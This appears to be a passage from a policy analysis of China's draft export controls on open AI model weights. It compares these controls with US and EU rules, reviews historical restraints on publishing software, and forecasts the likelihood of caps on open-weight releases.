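American export rules exclude anything a developer publishes, including on first release. The Chinese draft excludes only technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Publishing a new model above the limits would therefore count as exporting a restricted technology and require a licence.

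The ministry promises to apply "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures" to open-sourcing AI technology, which would let companies export almost as soon as they had filed. The same treatment would apply to running a company's own computing centre abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

Access through an online service would need no licence, because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and a hosted model's weights do not move. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the opposite position on Fable 5 in June.

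| How a foreign user gets a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website, online software or API (a connection for other programs) | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| Through a model on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
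| As a copy installed on the customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The lightweight version gives foreigners the model's weights, so the ministry's test can't fully explain why it needs no licence. Officials may assume that a model small enough to run on a phone transfers little technology. The exemption for services covers only restricted models, not models trained on core data, whose export would be banned. Foreigners might therefore not be allowed to use core-data models even through an app.

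A developer that installed its model on one German company's servers would need an ordinary licence, while one that published the weights for everyone, that company included, would get an automatic one. The American AI Diffusion Rule had a similar gap because it exempted open weights completely. The Chinese rule at least requires the developer to apply first, which gives officials a chance to examine the model before it is public. ChinaTechNews notes that people abroad had long been using DeepSeek's models, so the change matters mainly for future models.

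If a developer published a restricted model without a licence, the weights would be in the public domain, and the exclusion would apparently let everyone else copy and use them. Only the developer would have broken the rule, but that is probably enough to deter a company with offices, staff and investors in China.

### Whether an open release must be registered

The automatic licence is only in the draft, so until the ministries adopt the draft, a developer's only new duty is to register. The announcement lists the cases that require registration, and open release isn't among them, so one could infer that developers may keep publishing without telling anyone. The officials who wrote the announcement clearly had open source in mind, because they mentioned it a few lines earlier when they excluded technology already in the public domain.

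The better reading is that a developer must register before openly releasing a model on the draft list. An open licence lets anyone use the model, including people abroad, and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad requires registration. It would also be odd for the ministry to treat an open release as an export only after the catalogue is final.

The best evidence that China's export rules cover the publication of model weights comes from one company. On 23 October MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange that it had completed the Ministry of Commerce technology export registration required for open-sourcing some of its models and licensing them overseas. The notice covered both recently released models and ones that it expects to release, according to a brief item from the financial news service Yicai, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*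 (2026). A listed company has good reason to be over-cautious, so the notice doesn't prove that all of these models met the tests, but it does show that MiniMax, presumably after taking advice, thought that publishing weights counted as exporting technology.

The evening before, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had reported that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. In Stan's English version of the post, they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official permission. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a Chinese report of the same post, instead states that the companies had registered and had completed the open-sourcing and overseas licensing. Under the announcement, developers already have the right to do this until the catalogue changes, so registration doesn't confer it.

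The looser wording may still describe the practice fairly. A company that registers tells the ministry what it plans to publish and can expect to hear if officials object. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished the procedure within a week of the announcement, so it caused little delay. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

### Which models the tests would catch

The ministry has named no models, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders can apply only some of the tests.

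Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open model in the world when Moonshot AI announced it in July, according to People's Daily Online. It easily passes the size test, but Moonshot published the weights that month, so they would fall outside the rules. The same would apply to any version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 whose weights are already public. The preview of the largest version has about 2.4 trillion weights, according to the Japanese business site Timewell, though reported figures vary.

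Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is a harder case. Its 750 billion weights are well below the size limit, but if it matches much larger models, as Z.ai says, it might rank among the world's top ten and need a licence for that reason alone. The duty to register was already in force when Z.ai released it, so the company had to predict for itself how evaluators would rank a model few of them had tested.

Kimi K4 will probably be the first real test of the automatic licence. Its predecessor has 2.8 trillion weights, and K4 is unlikely to be much smaller. If its release is delayed until mid-2027, the new catalogue may be in force by then.

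When the new entries take effect depends on the ministries. They had published neither an amended draft nor a final list when Token Runner checked their pages on 28 October. In their last two revisions, a draft from the end of 2022 became final almost a year later, and a draft from January 2025 became final that July. A similar pace this time would put the new entries into force between the spring and autumn of 2027. The ministries could act faster, since they say they consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

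### Why require a licence and promise to grant it?

The ministry says it wants to encourage open source while keeping dangerous technology under control. It says most AI technology will remain free to export, and that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. It also promises extra help with technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, add that China used to rely on importing technology but now also exports it, so it needs to protect its own.

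The claim to encourage openness has some support. Of the options that officials discussed over the summer, they chose one of the mildest for open models, and the first two companies to register did so quickly. Unlike the United States, China did not exempt new open releases, which a sceptic could take as a sign that it wants to restrict them. But even officials who sincerely favoured open source would have had a reason to refuse an exemption, because it would have let any company avoid the ordinary licence by publishing its model.

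In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is using the draft to show that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so. Foreign start-ups and research institutions that depend on these models therefore have to take the possibility of a cutoff seriously. Her reading fits the design of the rule, since officials could hold up one release under an automatic licence without any new law. ByteDance's experience shows how much influence a catalogue entry can have without a public refusal.

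Thorbecke's reading and the ministry's are compatible, since a government can value open models and still want the means to stop one. Webster reached much the same conclusion in August, two months before the draft. He pointed out that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, and thought officials had not yet seen a model whose risks outweighed its benefits.

Open models have put Chinese technology into offices around the world and won young companies attention, investors and staff. They also undercut the prices of American companies that keep their best models closed. Chinese developers have too few chips to serve every potential customer while training their next models, so they benefit when users run the models on their own computers. That benefit would shrink if China had plenty of chips, and companies might then lobby less hard for the freedom to publish their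 models.

Webster thinks officials are unlikely to fear that dissidents will use open models against the Communist Party. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online would have to get past identity checks and surveillance, and the models already have some political discipline built into their weights. He thinks a threat of hacking against Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. The October draft supports him on both points. The ministry listed attacks on Chinese infrastructure first among its reasons for the AI entries, and none of the entries it described concerns political content.

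The draft also points to a trigger that has little to do with hacking. Its tests include whether a model is in the world's top ten and whether a foreigner is buying the company that made it. Officials would not need these tests if they feared only dangerous abilities. The tests protect an advantage over rivals, and they would matter more if Chinese models caught up with American ones. At present, a Chinese company that publishes its best model gives American companies little that they don't already have. If that model led the world, publishing it would give away the lead, and officials would have a stronger reason to refuse than they had with Kimi K3.

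## Forecasting a cap on open-weight releases

Whether states will cap open-weight releases depends on what counts as a cap. China already has one if a registration requirement counts, because its developers have had to register certain exports since October 2026. But no government bans its companies from publishing any model above a stated size, or is close to doing so.

### Four grades of cap

Officials could restrict open releases to four degrees:

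- **Registration:** the developer files details of the model and may then publish it.
- **Automatic licence:** the developer needs permission, which officials grant almost at once.
- **Refusable licence:** officials judge each application and turn some down.
- **General ban:** no developer may publish a model above a stated limit.

| Grade | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
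| Registration | In force since 16 October 2026, on the likelier reading of the rules | None for open weights | Near equivalent: developers must notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, but need not wait for an answer |
| Automatic licence | Proposed | None | None |
| Refusable licence | None for open weights | None for open weights, though officials imposed one on two hosted models for 18 days | None, though the Commission can request withdrawal |
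| General ban | Proposed for some models trained on core data | None | None |

Outsiders can't tell an automatic licence from a refusable one until officials refuse an application, so a forecast needs a visible test. It could reasonably count a licence as refusable once officials have turned down an open release or delayed it for more than 90 days. This test will miss some cases, because officials can warn a company privately and the company may then never apply.

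Chinese scholars have already argued for the stricter grades. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish models that bear on national security. Five months later the ministries introduced registration and proposed the licence. Huang Li would ban publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. That ban would go much further than the October draft, since most strong general-purpose models can find some flaws.

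### Thirteen earlier restraints

The table lists restraints on software and technical publications since 1978. The trigger for each is a rival's expected gain, a demonstrated capability, or an incident in which someone did harm.

| Case | Trigger | Months to restraint | Form | Months until relaxed | What relaxed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inventors' cipher devices, 1978 | Rival's gain | About 6 | Secrecy orders | 2 to 6 | Public criticism |
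| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Rival's gain | Under 1 | Injunction | 6 | Someone else published the idea |
| Encryption above 40 bits, 1992 | Rival's gain | No single event | Licence | About 90 | Exporters, foreign products, lawsuits |
| Printed-gun files, 2013 | Capability | Under 1 | Takedown order | 62, for four days | Settlement |
| Intrusion software, 2013 | Incident | About 30 | Licence | 48 | Researchers' objections |
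| TikTok's algorithm, 2020 | Rival's gain | Under 1 | Licence | Not relaxed | Nothing so far |
| Israeli hacking tools, 2021 | Incident | 4 | Fewer permitted countries | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese reports of software flaws, 2021 | Rival's gain | About 48 | Limits on publication | Not relaxed | Nothing so far |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Incident | About 5 | Sanctions | 31 | Court ruling |
| Closed AI weights, 2025 | Rival's gain | No single event | Licence | 4 | New administration |
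| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Capability | Under 1 | Licence | Under 1 | New safeguards and promises |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Capability | Under 1 | Informal request | Under 1 | Government tests |
| Largest Chinese models, 2026 | Capability and rival's gain | 6 | Registration | In force | Nothing so far |

Some of the starting dates are judgement calls. The count for Tornado Cash starts with a large North Korean theft in March 2022, the count for Chinese flaws with the 2017 ban on travel to foreign hacking contests, and the last row with the launch of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026.

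Officials who imposed restraints usually did so quickly, within about six months of the trigger in nine of the eleven cases where the trigger can be dated. Officials or courts later relaxed nine of the thirteen restraints, including all eight that were purely American, and five of those eight lasted six months or less. But none of the three Chinese restraints has been relaxed, and the only American restraint on files free to the public, the one on gun files, came back four days after it was relaxed.

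These rates are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if the thirteen cases were independent random draws, nine relaxations would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The cases aren't independent, because several came from the US export control system, and they aren't a random sample, because private requests that nobody disclosed are missing. Most also concerned commercial products rather than free publication.

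The biggest gap is that the table leaves out alarms that led to nothing. For open weights in the United States there have been at least four:

- In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA, and no official tried to stop the copies.
- In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have barred American open-weight releases, according to Just Security. Congress did not pass it.
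- In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Senator Josh Hawley proposed to ban the import and export of AI models between the United States and China, open ones included. Congress did not pass that either. The essay in Just Security that describes it also recalls California's SB 1047, a safety bill that covered open models and drew an intense backlash before the governor vetoed it.
- In July 2026 Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. American companies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, but by mid-October Washington had not blacklisted any open-weight developer in response, as Zhou reports.

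Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for such small samples, estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n trials. With no restraint after four alarms, the estimated chance of a restraint after the next one is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. Counting eight alarms would give 10%, and adding the June 2026 order to Anthropic as a fifth alarm, with a restraint, would give 29%. The estimate depends more on what is counted than on the formula. None of the four open models could do what Mythos can, so past inaction is weak evidence of how officials would treat one that could.

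### The argument for a cap, premise by premise

The case for expecting a cap has four premises:

1. A model's abilities will alarm officials.
2. The officials have the legal power to stop its open release, or can get it.
3. They can enforce the cap at the developer, before anyone downloads the weights.
4. They will judge that the gain in safety outweighs what their country loses to rivals.

Any state for which all four hold will probably impose a cap.

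AI hacking alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing in 2026, so the opening premise looks safe. But the alarm was about closed models, and it may fade before an open model catches up. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open model about six months behind. In that time, the makers of closed models could warn others and help them prepare. Another reason for calm, a senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models.

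Even real attacks might not lead governments to cap open-weight releases. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional wave of cyberattacks involving a powerful open Chinese model. Some in Beijing accept the damage for the sake of winning the technology race, while Washington bars government contractors from using Chinese open models but considers it silly to outlaw a file. Both reactions are believable. But officials find it harder to dismiss attacks on their own hospitals or power grids, and such an attack is likely enough over two or three years that a cap remains plausible.

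The legal premise varies most between countries. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a release, by law or by other means. In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials suggested treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. American officials would have to narrow the exclusion for published material or persuade Congress to act, and then defend the rule in court. The Commerce Department narrowed the exclusion for gun files without a vote in Congress, so officials could move faster than is implied by the objection that they would start only after an alarming model had appeared, too late for that model.

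Enforcing a cap at the developer is easy to imagine, because few companies can train such models and everyone knows who they are. But officials may not know which models to stop. In July 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* that nobody has reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. If officials set the threshold badly, a harmful model can pass and spread worldwide. British and American testers had only 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights. A cap also cannot prevent theft. So enforcement at the developer works when the developer obeys and officials recognise the danger, which probably covers most cases but not the worst one.

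The last premise is the weakest for the United States. R Street's *Model Panic*, from a think tank that favours free markets, asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only decides who has to look for it elsewhere. If a rival is four months behind, a cap imposed only by the United States delays public access by at most four months, but the country may lose customers for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week before 16 June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, all came from Chinese companies. After the order to Anthropic, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". An essay in Lawfare argues that the lost trust will be hard to repair, although the order lasted only 18 days.

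A cap would also not address one of the dangers officials cite most. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army. This possibility is a good reason to control chips, and it weakens any case for a cap based on military competition rather than crime.

A cap would deprive China of different advantages. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said in an interview, which Cheung and Wang quote, that his company has to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". DeepSeek's founder has put China's computing power at 5% of America's, and publishing lets foreign programmers improve Chinese models for free. These advantages matter as long as Chinese companies are short of chips and trust. But China would lose less to rivals than the United States would, since no American company publishes anything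 better.

### How far the encryption analogy goes

People who expect caps on AI to fail often point to encryption. The United States limited the key length of exported encryption for about eight years, then dropped almost all of the limits, mainly because businesses needed strong encryption and programmers anywhere could write it.

Businesses need capable AI too, but they could still use it under a cap on open weights. A foreign online shop in 1995 could not safely take orders with 40-bit keys, and American exporters had nothing stronger to sell it. If officials barred a company from publishing a model's weights, a shop could still use the same model as a hosted service, though it would lose some privacy and control and perhaps pay more. The exporters' best argument in the 1990s would be weaker now, except among customers who fear that the US government will cut off the service.

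AI also differs from encryption in who can supply it. A few good programmers could build strong encryption from published mathematics, and by 1999 researchers had found encryption products from 35 countries. Far fewer companies can train a leading AI model, and most of them are under US or Chinese jurisdiction, so those two governments could together restrict the supply in a way that 35 could not.

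However, anyone can copy a single open release, whereas each foreign encryption company had to build its own product and win its customers' trust. A cap would need only a few governments to take part, but it would fail if any of them stayed out. Distillation keeps increasing the number of developers who could release a powerful model anyway.

Almost the whole software industry fought the controls in the 1990s, but in 2026 it is divided, because open models undercut companies that sell access to closed ones. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests, while Nvidia and Meta signed the July letter against early restrictions. Some powerful companies would support a cap, or at least not oppose it.

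The harm from the key limits was easy to see, since any student could break a 40-bit key and publish the result, while NSA kept the benefits secret. With AI, the public may find the harm from a release easier to see than the harm from a restraint. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to what happens when one country restrains a product that others give away, as the United States would if it alone capped open-weight releases, but a poor guide to a cap that both major suppliers adopt.

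### Published forecasts and market prices

Few people have published odds on a release cap specifically. The closest are prices on Polymarket, a betting site where a share pays one dollar if an event happens, so its price in cents is roughly the event's probability in percent. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026), which tracks one such market, shows a price of 17 cents on 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Traders had bet only about $262 in total, and the buying and selling prices were five cents apart, so the implied probability could easily be several points off.

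The question also differs from a release cap. It counts any formal federal action meant to stop the American public from getting or using a downloadable model, even briefly. An order stopping an American company from publishing a new model probably would not count, because the terms describe models that people can already download. Traders were in effect pricing a ban on existing models, such as the Chinese ones.

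Traders thought other kinds of restraint more likely. On 4 July, three weeks after the order to Anthropic, they put the chance at 44% in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026). A few days later, Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model* traded at 22 cents, though on less than $25 of trading. The prices come from different days and small markets, but they fit the American record, in which officials have acted on hosted models but not on open ones.

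Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, have considered broader questions:

- On 30 October 2025 they gave 37% to Manifold's *will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight AI models?*, with a deadline of March 2026. A politician had to call for a ban, and a call for regulation was not enough.
- On 9 May 2026 they put the chance of a national ban or heavy restriction by the end of the year at 32%, in Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced AI*. Heavy restriction included licensing with severe limits, so one could argue that the June order met the terms a month later.

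In April 2026 Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, estimated when the trigger might arrive. Its average forecast for an open model with the abilities of Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Kimi K3 failed to write the most serious exploits in July, which makes the later part of that range more likely. Sentinel also gives a 73% chance that a Chinese company will have a model as capable as Fable 5 by March 2027. The two estimates are compatible because the second uses a score for general ability and does not require the company to publish the weights.

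Commentators tend to expect open releases to end but don't say when. Alexander thinks open weights "probably won't be long-term sustainable" but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political capital on a ban now. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri sees China's draft controls as a sign that the country may be moving away from its long embrace of open models, and considers what that means for countries that want AI under their own control. The Straits Times columnist thinks a cutoff could be even more devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions than for China's own AI industry.

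### A joint limit between the United States and China

Neither government appears to have proposed a joint limit on open releases, and the ideas in circulation concern AI development instead. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether the two countries will agree to limit frontier development. Its forecasters put the chance of a purely American restriction on computing capacity before 2050 at 39.9%.

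Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for speed limits on frontier development. Rhodium Group explains that, on this view, the United States should slow down only if China does too, and supporters hope to slow China by tightening chip controls. Because those controls would limit China without its agreement, Beijing would be unlikely to respond by cooperating on releases.

A joint release cap would be easier to check than a joint limit on training. A government can hide a training run, but each side would know within hours if the other's developers had released a model in breach of the deal. Neither side could undo the release, so the deal would depend on punishing the developer or the government afterwards. The two sides might not need a treaty. If China's licence took effect and officials used it to hold back a dangerous model, Washington could do the same, and each would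 know that its own cap was gaining more time than it would alone.

China has reasons to avoid such a deal. It founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 28 other countries, and its officials present open models as help for the developing world. Chinese researchers describe open releases as something American regulators can't easily block. Beijing would give up an advantage, while American companies already keep their best models mostly closed.

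### Signs to watch

Several developments would raise the odds of a cap:

- **An open model that matches Mythos at hacking.** The clearest evidence would be exploits that give an attacker full control of a computer, which Kimi K3 never managed in official tests.
- **An attack that investigators trace to an open model.** It would matter most in Beijing if the victims were Chinese.
- **An American developer with a strong model to publish.** State of AI, an industry review, reports that Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to become America's open frontier laboratory. If it or another company reached the level of Mythos, officials would have to choose between supporting open models and fearing them.
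- **A proposal to narrow the exclusion for published weights.** The Commerce Department would probably have to announce it in the Federal Register, so outsiders would get some warning.
- **Looser American chip controls.** Rhodium Group estimates that, if Washington takes a more transactional approach, the American lead in computing power could shrink to three to five times China's by 2030. Chinese companies could then serve more customers themselves and would have less need to publish. Strict enforcement could leave the gap as wide as 17 times if China's own chip production grows slowly.

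Other developments would lower the odds of a cap. Chinese officials might approve Kimi K4 within days, or drop the test of whether a model ranks in the world's top ten. Congress might pass a safety law that covers only hosted models. Repeated releases without a serious attack would also make officials less nervous. Chinese developers have kept publishing so far, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the October draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

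Within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to overtake Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for building websites. Many observers would expect such a lead to matter, but Beijing still let Moonshot publish the weights. Officials may need a broader lead before they want to protect it.

### Separate judgements for three governments

The probabilities in this table are the author's judgements. Each is the chance that a government will, by the end of 2028, apply that grade of cap or a stricter one to open releases by its own developers.

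| Grade | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | In force | 35% | In force, in effect |
| Automatic licence | 85% | 25% | 5% |
| Refusable licence | 35% | 20% | 4% |
| General ban above a limit | 10% | 4% | 2% |

China is the most likely to go further because its officials need no new powers and face no serious court challenge. They have drafted the licence and published the limits, and none of the earlier Chinese restraints in the table has loosened. The main doubt about the automatic licence is whether the ministries will weaken or drop it after hearing from companies. The 35% chance of a refusal would be higher if it included private warnings. The estimate is as low as 35% because Chinese companies gain so much from publishing while they are short of chips, and because the ministries made a point of promising quick approval.

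The American estimate for a refusable licence multiplies four judgements, one for each premise of the argument. Each assumes that the earlier premises hold:

- 70% that an American developer will be ready to publish a model about as capable as Mythos;
- 50% that officials will by then have the legal power to stop it, or will claim to;
- 95% that they could enforce a cap at the developer;
- 60% that they would use the power despite the foreign competition.

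0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20

The result is sensitive to the middle figures, and would be 10% if the chance of legal power were 25%. Politics could raise or lower it. The new Democratic Congress is more likely to pass a safety law, and open models lost a prominent corporate backer when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November, according to Rhodium Group. But the Trump administration still supports open models, and the president would have to sign any new law. An informal request to one American company to delay an open release is more likely than any formal rule, at about 40%, because officials need no new power to make the request and OpenAI has already agreed to a similar one for a hosted model.

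The European Union already has a notification duty and a power to request withdrawal, so it has little reason to require a licence as well. The author estimates a chance of about 10% that the Commission will formally request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of an open-weight model by the end of 2028. A Chinese model would be a more likely target than a French one. CFG, a European think tank, warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models only replaces one dependency with another. If that worry grew, the Commission might act against foreign models for reasons largely unrelated to dangerous abilities, and European developers could keep publishing.
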